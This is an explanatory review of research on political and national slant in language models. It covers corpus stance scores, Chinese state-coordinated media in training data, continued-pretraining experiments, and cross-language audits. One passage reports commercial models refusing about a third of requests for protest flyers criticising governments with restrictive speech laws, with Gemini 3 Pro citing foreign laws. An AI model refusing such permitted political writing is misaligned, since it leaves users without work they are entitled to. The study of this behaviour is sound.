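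*The Guardian* and HuffPost are the largest sources on the left. On the right, *National Review*, *The Telegraph* and *The Spectator* appear in Dolma, but less often than online communities and outlets such as FreeRepublic and Townhall. The right-leaning part of Dolmino is almost entirely blog posts, and its more prominent sources include the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, both fundamentalist Christian sites.

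Some of this reflects the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogspot.com among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl. By contrast, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes C4, an older English corpus, as skewed toward Wikipedia, patents and established American news outlets such as *The New York Times*. But established right-leaning news nearly disappears from Dolmino, whose developers picked its sources for quality. This fits the worry that selecting pages for quality can change the political balance, though nobody has shown which of the developers' choices had this effect.

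The difference could affect even-handedness even if the two sides had equal numbers of documents. A model that learned the progressive case from newspaper editors and the conservative case from bloggers may write a better essay for the progressive side, though Ceron and colleagues did not test this.

OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised the arguments in left- and right-leaning documents from the first 300 tokens of each, so its summaries are broad impressions. On climate change, right-leaning documents stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and caution about regulation, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency, scientific authority and wholesale change. On Christianity, right-leaning documents defended biblical authority, while left-leaning ones criticised abuses by churches.

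### The stance score

A single left–right label can hide a corpus that leans one way on climate and another on immigration. The researchers therefore labelled the political documents again, this time for or against eight policies, and computed a stance score for each policy:

S = (A − D)/(A + D)

A is the number of documents that agree with the policy and D the number that disagree. Documents that take no position drop out. The score is 1 if every document with a position agrees, −1 if every one disagrees, and 0 if they split evenly. In Dolma, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, so

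S = (1,513 − 376)/(1,513 + 376) = 1,137/1,889 ≈ 0.60

A score of 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80% to 20%. It doesn't measure volume, so ten documents could produce the same score as ten thousand.

The next table applies the formula to the counts in the latest version of the study, which relabelled the Olmo 2 data with newer models. The Pile is Pythia's training corpus.

| Policy | Dolma | RefinedWeb | The Pile | Fine-tuning examples |
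|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Minority rights and gender equality | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| A larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| International cooperation | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Policing and surveillance | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Limits on immigration | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Free markets and deregulation | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
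| Spending cuts | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.53 |

The lean varies widely by topic. Documents in the Pile favour environmental protection by more than three to one but are nearly evenly split on limiting immigration, with 459 in favour and 533 against. A model that reproduced these proportions would favour environmental protection and be close to balanced on immigration, so an average over all eight policies would describe neither very well.

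The three pretraining corpora have very similar political content. Ceron and colleagues compared them using Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The average across the pretraining corpora is 0.96 in the latest version of their paper. This is probably because developers build the corpora largely from the same Common Crawl pages and differ mainly in how they filter them. Switching between English corpora therefore adds little political variety. The corpora do differ in how strongly they lean, which correlation does not measure. RefinedWeb and the Pile both differ significantly from Olmo 3's pretraining corpora on free markets and international cooperation.

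*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4, using a language model to annotate text from the perspectives of several invented personas. It found strong progressive leanings on abortion, gender equality and gay and transgender rights, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. In the table above, by contrast, free markets and spending cuts are among the most one-sided policies. The two counts used different corpora, topics and labelling methods, so it isn't clear which result would hold for the English web in general.

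### Do the models match their corpora?

To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues asked them to agree or disagree with statements from European voting-advice websites, which help voters find the party closest to their views. They reworded and negated the statements to check whether the answers were consistent. Then they correlated each model's eight scores with those of its training text.

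In the April 2026 version, the average correlation was 0.87. The Olmo 2 base model had a correlation of 0.88 with Dolma. After supervised fine-tuning, and again after preference training, its correlation with the data from that stage was 0.93. The correlation was 0.82 for Falcon 2 and 0.63 for Pythia. In the latest version, the average is 0.88.

The base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on most policies, but more weakly, and its answers varied more with the wording of the questions. The researchers conclude that most of the lean forms in pretraining, but say they can't tell whether later training strengthened the model's stances or only made its answers more consistent.

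A correlation of 0.87 falls well short of proving that models absorb the politics of their corpora, because each correlation is calculated from only eight policies. With eight points, a measured value of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98. The rise from 0.88 to 0.93 during training is therefore no evidence of a real change, and Pythia's 0.63 is not statistically significant.

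The wording of the policies causes a bigger problem. The researchers code support for the first four policies in the table as left-wing and support for the last four as right-wing, so anything that leans left will get positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. A crude model that gave the most left-wing answer to every question would score 1 on the first four policies and −1 on the others. Its correlation with Dolma would be 0.93, higher than that of the real base model. The high correlations show that the models and the corpora both lean left, but they are far weaker evidence that a model's view of, say, immigration comes from the documents about immigration.

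The cause is even harder to identify because the corpora are similar. If Dolma and RefinedWeb have nearly the same scores, a model trained only on one will match the other almost as well.

The labels are also imperfect. The first stance classifier did well on immigration but poorly on law and order. The newer ones are better, but about three in ten of their labels on law and order are still wrong. Even the two people who labelled the test documents agreed only moderately on economic policy (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

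The researchers checked their left–right classifier mainly against American news and speeches in the US Congress. That suits American politics, but many European parties don't fit the American pattern. Poland's Law and Justice party, for example, combines generous welfare benefits with opposition to immigration. A document supporting the party would count as left-wing in one row of the table and right-wing in another.

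### A test with Supreme Court cases

Some of these problems are smaller in an earlier study. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models with five corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases, and had survey answers from 1,500 to 2,158 Americans on each case. One case asked whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, as did 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

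For each case, the team searched the corpora for keywords. A search on lethal injection, for example, returned 206 documents from Dolma. The team used Llama 3 to rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and took the average as the corpus's position. On 80 documents that people also rated, the human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68. The researchers asked eight models about each case 30 times, using six wordings.

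The answers of two versions of the first Olmo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the positions in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. A correlation of 0.63 means the corpus's position accounts for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers from case to case. Both correlations are lower than 0.87, but they are based on four times as many questions.

The survey makes this evidence more convincing. If the models matched Dolma only because both lean left, they should match Democrats about as well. Xu and colleagues checked this with the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, and found that both Olmo models matched the corpora significantly better than they matched Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. The result did not hold for the larger Llama 3 model, whose correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, a public stand-in for its training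 text, and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o also matched the public corpora better than it matched people, although OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. Its training text may well resemble Dolma, but the match could also come from using Llama 3 to rate all the documents. If Llama 3 tends to interpret ambiguous documents in line with its own political leaning, and other models share that leaning, the corpora will appear to match the models more closely than they do.

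BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the three corpora that matched most of the other models. Xu and colleagues suggest that its training text in other languages contained a different mix of political views. They did not examine that text, so this is a guess, but counts of English documents may not explain the political leanings of models trained on many languages.

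### The trouble with foreign policy

Foreign policy was an exception to the pattern in the earlier versions of the count by Ceron and colleagues. About 5% of the political documents in Dolma supported an "open foreign policy" and about 5% opposed it, giving a stance score near 0, yet the Olmo 2 base model's answers favoured it. Much of this mismatch may be due to a difference in subject, since the statements put to the models came from European voting-advice sites and concerned the European Union, while the documents concerned the Middle East, Russia and US policy.

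The exception disappears in the latest version. The newer classifier found 859 documents in Dolma for an open foreign policy and 534 against, and all the other corpora also contain more documents for it than against. Labelling errors may therefore have caused some of the original mismatch. But even with a better classifier, the statements and the documents are not about the same thing, so the new agreement between model and corpus on this policy could be partly luck.

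Even a perfect count in this category would give little information about which side texts take in disputes between states. The researchers define an open foreign policy as support for international cooperation, trade, alliances and global institutions. An article in favor of NATO members arming Ukraine and an article in favor of Russia's military pact with Belarus could both count, because each supports an alliance, even though they take opposite sides in the war. Coding this support as left-wing adds to the confusion, because both major US parties backed NATO and freer trade for decades.

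The finding that English corpora lean left can't be extended to disputes such as the one over Crimea. The count puts *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph* on opposite sides of the left-right divide, but both newspapers treat Russia's annexation as illegal.

### Counting by country

To be relevant to international disputes, a count has to sort documents by whose account they give. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* does this for state media, a category that includes both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English FineWeb corpus, American state media supplied 15.7 million pages, Russian 8.3 million, British 6.4 million and Chinese 2.4 million. These counts include some repeats, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each web crawl but not across crawls.

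Russian state media thus have a larger presence in English than British public broadcasting does. Russia's English-language state outlets cover world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine, and the two take opposing positions on Crimea. A model could therefore learn the Russian government's framing of many conflicts to which Russia is not a party, without a comparable Ukrainian account of them.

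Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase came when independent publishers began blocking web crawlers in 2024, while most controlled outlets did not. The researchers used 2025 classifications of the outlets for every year. With 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%. But state media as a whole make up well under 1% of the English pages in the corpus.

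Private newspapers, blogs and reference sites supply far more text, but sorting it by country is difficult. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in web addresses to try to assign a country to all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. They succeeded for only 25.6% of the documents, and with high confidence for only 7.7%. In a sample of the high-confidence group, the assigned country matched the one declared in the page's code only 41% of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn that the labels don't identify where an author lives or whom a page is for. The labels also don't identify which side an author supports, since a website registered in Britain can argue for Kyiv or for Moscow.

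## Changing the training text: the case of state-controlled media

Counting the documents in a corpus doesn't show what a model learns from them. The correlations that Ceron and colleagues found between corpora and models could arise because both lean left for separate reasons. A more direct test is to change the training text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answers change.

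### Partisan news and Reddit posts

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this experiment. The team collected six sets of English text of about equal size. Three came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets, and three from Reddit forums that were left-leaning, right-leaning or not about politics. The team continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each set. They then gave the models the Political Compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10.

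The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit forums had an especially large effect, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, news changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points and Reddit by 1.60. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

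The new leanings also affected how well the models detected hate speech. The RoBERTa trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 at detecting hate speech against Black people, while the one trained on right-leaning news scored 88.8. The right-leaning version did better on hate speech against men, scoring 86.9 to the left-leaning version's 85.6.

RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so the researchers had it fill in a missing word such as "agree" or "oppose". The experiment shows that added text can shift a model's stance, at least in models far smaller than today's. But the researchers chose text for its partisanship, and most of a web crawl is about other things. Waight and colleagues investigated whether one side's account is common enough on the ordinary web to have a similar effect. They ran six studies, five of them about China.

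### Scripted news on the Chinese web

China is a good case because researchers can count articles that show its government's control of the press. Central authorities send newspapers scripts for some articles, and earlier research had identified 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed one. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both sets state-coordinated media, meaning text that a government has scripted or selected for publication.

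They searched for it in CulturaX, a public corpus in 167 languages made from Common Crawl. Their measure was cosine similarity, applied to the five-word sequences in each document. If every sequence occurs only once, this is the number of shared sequences divided by the square root of the product of the two documents' totals. Two documents with 100 sequences each, 20 of them shared, have a similarity of

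20/√(100 × 100) = 0.2

The researchers counted a pair as a match if its similarity was 0.2 or higher. To check this threshold, two assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The match rate was close to that average for documents that mention football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword, for documents that mention political leaders and institutions. The higher rates matter more here because a model asked about Xi Jinping relies mainly on what it learned from text about him.

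State-coordinated text is also common compared with independent sources. The researchers found 41 times as many matches for it as documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site. That count of Wikipedia documents leaves out copies on other websites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the government's, the ratio fell to 12.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked official websites would therefore leave most of this text in the corpus. Most of the matches are pages that share only some passages with official articles, often because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet.

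This count shows that the text is available to anyone who trains a model on the Chinese web. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic used it, since neither company publishes its corpus. Some matching passages may also be accurate, since a scripted article can give the correct date of a party congress.

### Completing official phrases

To find out whether commercial models were trained on such text, Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if turning the model's continuation into the real ending required changing less than 40% of the characters. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases by this measure. These rates were at least as high as those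 for 1,000 phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web.

The percentages are low, but models can reproduce only a small part of their training text. Earlier research put this at about 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters. The completions are therefore good evidence that these phrases were in the training text. They are weaker evidence of which sources the phrases came from, since the same slogans appear on ministry websites and in articles that criticise the slogans. The models also completed some randomly chosen passages from scripted articles, which makes it more likely that whole articles were in the training text.

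A model can memorise a slogan without adopting its politics, just as a historian can recite Soviet slogans without being a communist. For example, a model can complete a sentence about Xi Jinping Thought and still describe China as a dictatorship when asked.

### Training Llama on scripted news

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Waight and colleagues changed the training text themselves. They used Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, which had seen little Chinese and almost certainly very little Chinese state media. They continued the pretraining of separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

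- scripted newspaper articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with the same mix of broad topics, years and lengths
- documents of similar length from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated text

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then trained every version on the same 6,706 sample instructions and answers, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. For each question, GPT-4o compared the version's answer with that of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training, and chose the one more favourable to China.

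After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer on almost 80% of the 144 questions. If the extra training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

The most informative result is that scripted news had more effect than unscripted news. Both kinds of article were in Chinese, covered similar subjects and came from state-controlled newspapers, so language alone can't explain the difference. The match is imperfect because the topic categories were as broad as "local politics". The difference in effect probably understates the government's total influence, since it also controls the newspapers that supplied the unscripted articles.

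The researchers published some of the answers that the models gave after 64,000 examples:

| Text added to Llama 2 | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence results |
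| Scripted news | No, it is a people's democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The answers about autocracy fit the overall result, but those about elections fit it less clearly. All four models described the elections as at least partly fair. The one trained on general web text gave perhaps the worst answer, since no party in China can compete with the Communists for power. The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so it is compatible with the mostly small shifts that Feng and colleagues found.

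The effect spread to other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. These languages rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with the simplified Chinese training text. Answers in English also became more favourable to China, though less so than answers in Chinese. A government's text in its own language can therefore have some effect on what English-speaking users read. Answers about other countries changed much less.

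Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, because they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. One difference is that the scripted articles came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. The first 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, whereas Meta had originally trained the model on about 2 trillion. If the same articles had been scattered through the original corpus, they would probably have had much less effect.

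The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. It weakened when they translated the sample instructions into Chinese, which suggests that later training in a language can undo some of the effect. Commercial assistants receive far more of this later training than Llama 2 did here, and it can also add its own slant.

### The same question in Chinese and English

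Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of the same influence. If Chinese state media mainly affect answers in Chinese, a commercial model that has learned from them should give answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that raters saw each pair in a single language and did not know which answer was originally Chinese. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, about chance, on questions about other countries. The team had preregistered this test.

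When a model judged the answers instead of the assistants, it rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was larger in each company's bigger model, so increasing a model's size does not seem to remove it. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

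Questions written by researchers can be unrealistically blunt, for example "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" The team therefore repeated the comparison with 822 prompts that real users had typed into a ChatGPT-based chatbot and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese. The team estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the chatbot data were about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these conversations, 46 users wanted the chatbot to write something and 29 wanted information or an opinion.

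These comparisons show that the language of a question affects the answer, which could happen for several reasons. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China without any instruction from the state. The Chinese word for "autocrat" may have a different tone from the English one. Developers may also do less post-training in Chinese. The Llama experiment partly supports the first explanation, since general Chinese web text also made the model more favourable to China. But censors remove criticism from the Chinese web, so even ordinary writing there partly reflects state control.

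Models may also avoid criticising a government because they have learned that its laws forbid criticism, even if they haven't absorbed the government's praise for itself. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models for political material such as protest flyers. On average, they refused 34% of requests to criticise governments in countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer countries. The Board ran the test from Australia, where those laws don't apply. In most of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, Gemini 3 Pro cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy.

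### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media explains the Chinese results, other countries with controlled media should show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Most text in such a language probably comes from one media system. The 70% threshold includes Ukraine but excludes Russia and every country whose main language is English, Arabic or Spanish.

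Researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders. In countries with less press freedom, answers were more favourable to the country and its government in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while some other results were slightly less favourable in the national language.

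This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways. The least free group includes Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Vietnam, while the freest consists of Nordic and Baltic countries. A model trained on little Turkmen text might give vague, polite answers in Turkmen about everything. The researchers checked for this by asking about the United States and China in each language. They mostly didn't find the same pattern, although answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries. General politeness is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a model could still have less information about Turkmenistan's problems when answering in Turkmen than in English.

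The studies make a stronger case for state influence together than any one of them does alone. People's tendency to write warmly about their own country could explain the gap between Chinese and English answers, but not why scripted articles changed Llama 2 more than unscripted ones. It could explain the link with press freedom only if people in less free countries are more patriotic or more afraid to criticise. Still, nobody has measured how much of the gap in any commercial model comes from state-coordinated text.

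Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in the training text and used mainly in one country. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, they found signs that public health agencies, and not only propaganda ministries, influence models in a similar way.

Some believe the influence of state media has been unintentional so far. Others think some governments are already trying to influence models. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, who says foreign propaganda outlets often publish text mainly to get false claims into AI models. The Chinese results could have arisen without such a plan, because web crawlers can also collect the free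 articles a government publishes for its own citizens.

### Newer models

Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Peer review took almost a year and a half, according to the team's account in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated several of the studies on 2026 models and put the results on a companion website.

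The website's *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and all nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Its *Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable answers in the national languages of countries with less press freedom. These replications make it hard to dismiss the original results as a flaw of early chatbots.

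The methods changed somewhat, however. A panel of six models judged most of the answers, and the team excluded any question that a model refused in either language. In the comparison of Chinese and English, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions. If it refused mainly the most sensitive ones, the gap measured on the remaining questions may be misleading.

According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer models also complete more phrases from state-coordinated media than older ones did. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The team told the newer models to continue the text without commentary, let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and looked for the correct ending anywhere in the output. Comparing types of phrase within each model is more reliable, and the models still completed official phrases more often than phrases from general web text.

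### English as the baseline

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the newer models, was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable to China and used official terms such as "whole-process people's democracy".

The same problem applies to the prevailing international narrative in English. Suppose a panel of fair-minded readers rated answers about China's government from −5 (very hostile) to 5 (very flattering), with 0 being fair. One model scores 2 in Chinese and 0 in English, while another scores 0 in Chinese and −2 in English. The tests by Waight and colleagues would give the same result for both models, since each has a gap of 2 points, although the first is slanted in Chinese and the second in English.

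The researchers chose English as the baseline because it dominates the training text and because some research suggests that models use it internally when they answer in other languages. These are reasons to treat English as a model's default, but not to assume that the English answers are neutral. The researchers also repeated the study of 37 countries with Spanish and Chinese as baselines, and got similar results except for Claude Sonnet with the Chinese baseline. These results rule out a peculiarity of English as the explanation for the pattern across countries, but they don't show how far the English answers are from a fair account.

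None of this means that English-language news is as slanted as Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues' conditions for influence apply only partly to English. Articles in English are plentiful, and newspapers often reprint the same agency reports, so phrases repeat. But English is abundant in the training text, it isn't used mainly in one country, and no single government controls what appears in it.

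### A matching experiment in English

To measure the influence of English news directly, researchers would have to do for English what Waight and colleagues did for Chinese. The hardest part would be finding a suitable model. Llama 2 was useful because its training text contained so little Chinese, but almost nine tenths of that text was in English. Researchers could train a smaller model from scratch on a corpus without articles about a particular dispute, or use an existing model and choose a conflict that began after its training text ends. Training from scratch would give clearer results, but the cost would limit how many versions they could compare.

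Researchers would need several sets of English articles about the same events, matched by date and length. For a border war, one set could contain agency reports and official statements that follow the prevailing international narrative. Others could come from the opposing government's English-language media and from newspapers in countries that support neither side. A set of general English text would show how much of any change came from additional training alone. Ideally, researchers would vary the number of articles and mix them in throughout pretraining, since adding them at the end probably exaggerates their effect.

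Researchers would also need a better standard for judging the answers than comparing them with answers in another language. They could check the answers against a list of established facts, including facts awkward for each side, and ask readers from several countries to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If training on agency reports made a model more favourable to Ukraine, for example, this would show that the model had absorbed the agencies' account, but not whether its answers had become less accurate.

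The closest existing experiment, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), tested how readily models accept arguments from simulated left- and right-leaning users. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users, even when both groups defended the same position. For instance, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user might oppose it because it gives the state too much power.

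The researchers then trained models on articles about the same 52,304 subjects from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Depending on the text, this training could largely erase the models' preference for left-leaning users or reverse it. This is good evidence that the content of English text can change a model's political behaviour when the subjects stay the same. But Grokipedia may differ from Wikipedia in style as well as politics, and the extra training came after the models had learned from the English web.

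Neither this experiment nor the one by Feng and colleagues tested disputes between states. No one appears to have published a comparable experiment using English news about such a dispute, so the effect of the prevailing international narrative on models' answers in English has not been measured.

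## Comparing models before and after post-training

Some companies publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it. Comparing the two can show which stage of training a slant comes from, without retraining either model. Two studies made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, concluded that models acquire their preferences between countries in post-training. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, concluded that models' unequal treatment of political parties comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly changes it.

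Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what they measured. Bladon and Bent made models choose which of two countries had behaved better, while Lerner and Yvon measured how well models predicted politicians' words.

### Choosing between two countries

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short accounts of clashes between two states, with blanks for the countries' names. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. Other scenarios involve border skirmishes, cyber attacks, espionage and trade. They filled the blanks with each of the 28 possible pairs from a list of eight countries, including China, the United States, France and Indonesia. A model with no national preferences should judge the shooting the same way whether the aircraft is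 Chinese or Japanese.

Models can also favor an answer for reasons unrelated to politics, such as it being listed first. The researchers therefore used two versions of each type of scenario, one with country A as the aggressor and one with it as the defender. They also swapped the order of the two names and averaged the results.

They then asked which country acted more justifiably in each scenario and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second, while a model that picks China both times may only be reacting to the name. The researchers kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the choice of country reversed between the questions in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language (14 models, each tested in English, French and Chinese).

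The main results don't depend on discarding more than half the scenarios. With a threshold of 50%, 75 scenarios pass and the effects keep the same direction. The filter may still exaggerate the size of the effects, since it selects the scenarios on which models have the clearest preferences.

The table gives the results in English for the seven model families. The scores are log-odds, averaged over China's opponents, and positive numbers favour China.

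| Model family | Developer's country | Base model | After post-training | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 for China |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 for China |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | 1.1 to 1 against |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | 2.1 to 1 against |
| Llama 3 | United States | Slightly negative | −0.96 | 2.6 to 1 against |
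| Gemma 4 | United States | Slightly negative | −1.01 | 2.7 to 1 against |
| Mistral | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | 16 to 1 against |

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the log-odds converts them into odds. Qwen's final score of 2.91 gives e^2.91 ≈ 18, or odds of 18 to 1 in China's favour. Its base model had odds of e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86, slightly worse than even. The odds therefore rose by a factor of e^(2.91 + 0.15) = e^3.06, or about 21. Bladon and Bent call this an "18× shift in odds", but 18 is the final odds.

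Six of the seven families moved in the direction that the researchers associate with the developer's country. All three Western families became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese families became more favourable. GLM moved a long way toward China but ended up roughly neutral, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Mistral, which is French, disfavoured France when asked in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when asked in French (+0.45).

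Qwen's preference for China also depended heavily on the other country. It favoured China over Japan by about 80 to 1 but over Indonesia by only about 2 to 1. Among invented countries, Qwen's favourite was "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and its least favourite was "Bretherland", which sounds English. Mistral put Bretherland first. These results suggest that the preference doesn't require knowledge of what a country has done.

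### Weak points in the country test

Seven families are too few to establish that models side with their makers. If each family were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move in the predicted direction in 8 of 128 possible outcomes. Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this to 16 of 128, a probability of 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test that takes the size of each shift into account gives 0.032, but Qwen and Mistral account for more than half of the total shift.

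Mistral's results are also the least reliable of the seven. The test only works if a model answers "A" or "B", and Mistral's base model gave those two answers a combined probability of 0.04%, while the post-trained version gave them 9% in English. Its log-odds therefore compare two answers it would almost never give, and Bladon and Bent warn that this limitation applies to every conclusion about Mistral.

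The researchers call six of the base models "near neutral", which is again generous. They leave out GLM because its published base model may already have had some training on instructions. All six scores are negative, from −0.15 to −0.73, and −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. The lean is modest, but it is in the direction one might expect if the models had absorbed something from Western news.

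Bladon and Bent regard Qwen 2.5 as their best evidence that slant doesn't come from pretraining. They describe its corpus as mainly Chinese, so if slant came from the corpus, the base model should have favoured China. But Takase and Honda estimated that nearly three quarters of the training text for Qwen 3, the next version, was English. If Qwen 2.5 had a similar mix, the base model's neutrality isn't surprising. The contrast between Qwen's base model and its assistant is still convincing, because both learned from the same corpus.

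The 18 to 1 figure is also a poor guide to what a user would read. When the researchers let the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, Qwen's score fell to 0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Its choices split almost evenly between China and its opponents, because it tended to pick answer B whichever country that was. GLM, by contrast, moved from near neutral to about 12 to 1 against China. The direction matched the original test in six of the seven families, but the sizes can't be taken literally.

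The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the incidents were invented. The researchers left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang because those topics don't fit a template in which the countries can swap places. They could not tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, or whether anyone intended them. Training a model to be helpful or to avoid offence could shift its answers about countries as a side effect, so the evidence is not enough to blame "the humans", as the paper's title does.

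### Why questionnaires fail on base models

A more basic problem is that a base model may have preferences that a test cannot draw out. This problem appeared in early work such as *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, in which Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 assistants and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On most tests, the assistants scored left of centre and the base models scored close to the centre.

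This is weaker evidence that post-training causes the lean than it seems, because the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from scores from random answers. About 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% of the assistants'. Even the base models' seemingly valid replies were often hard to interpret. Rozado and the model judge agreed on 93% of a sample of assistants' replies but only 56% of base models' replies. Contradictory answers also cancel out, so a model that answers inconsistently can get the same score as a moderate one.

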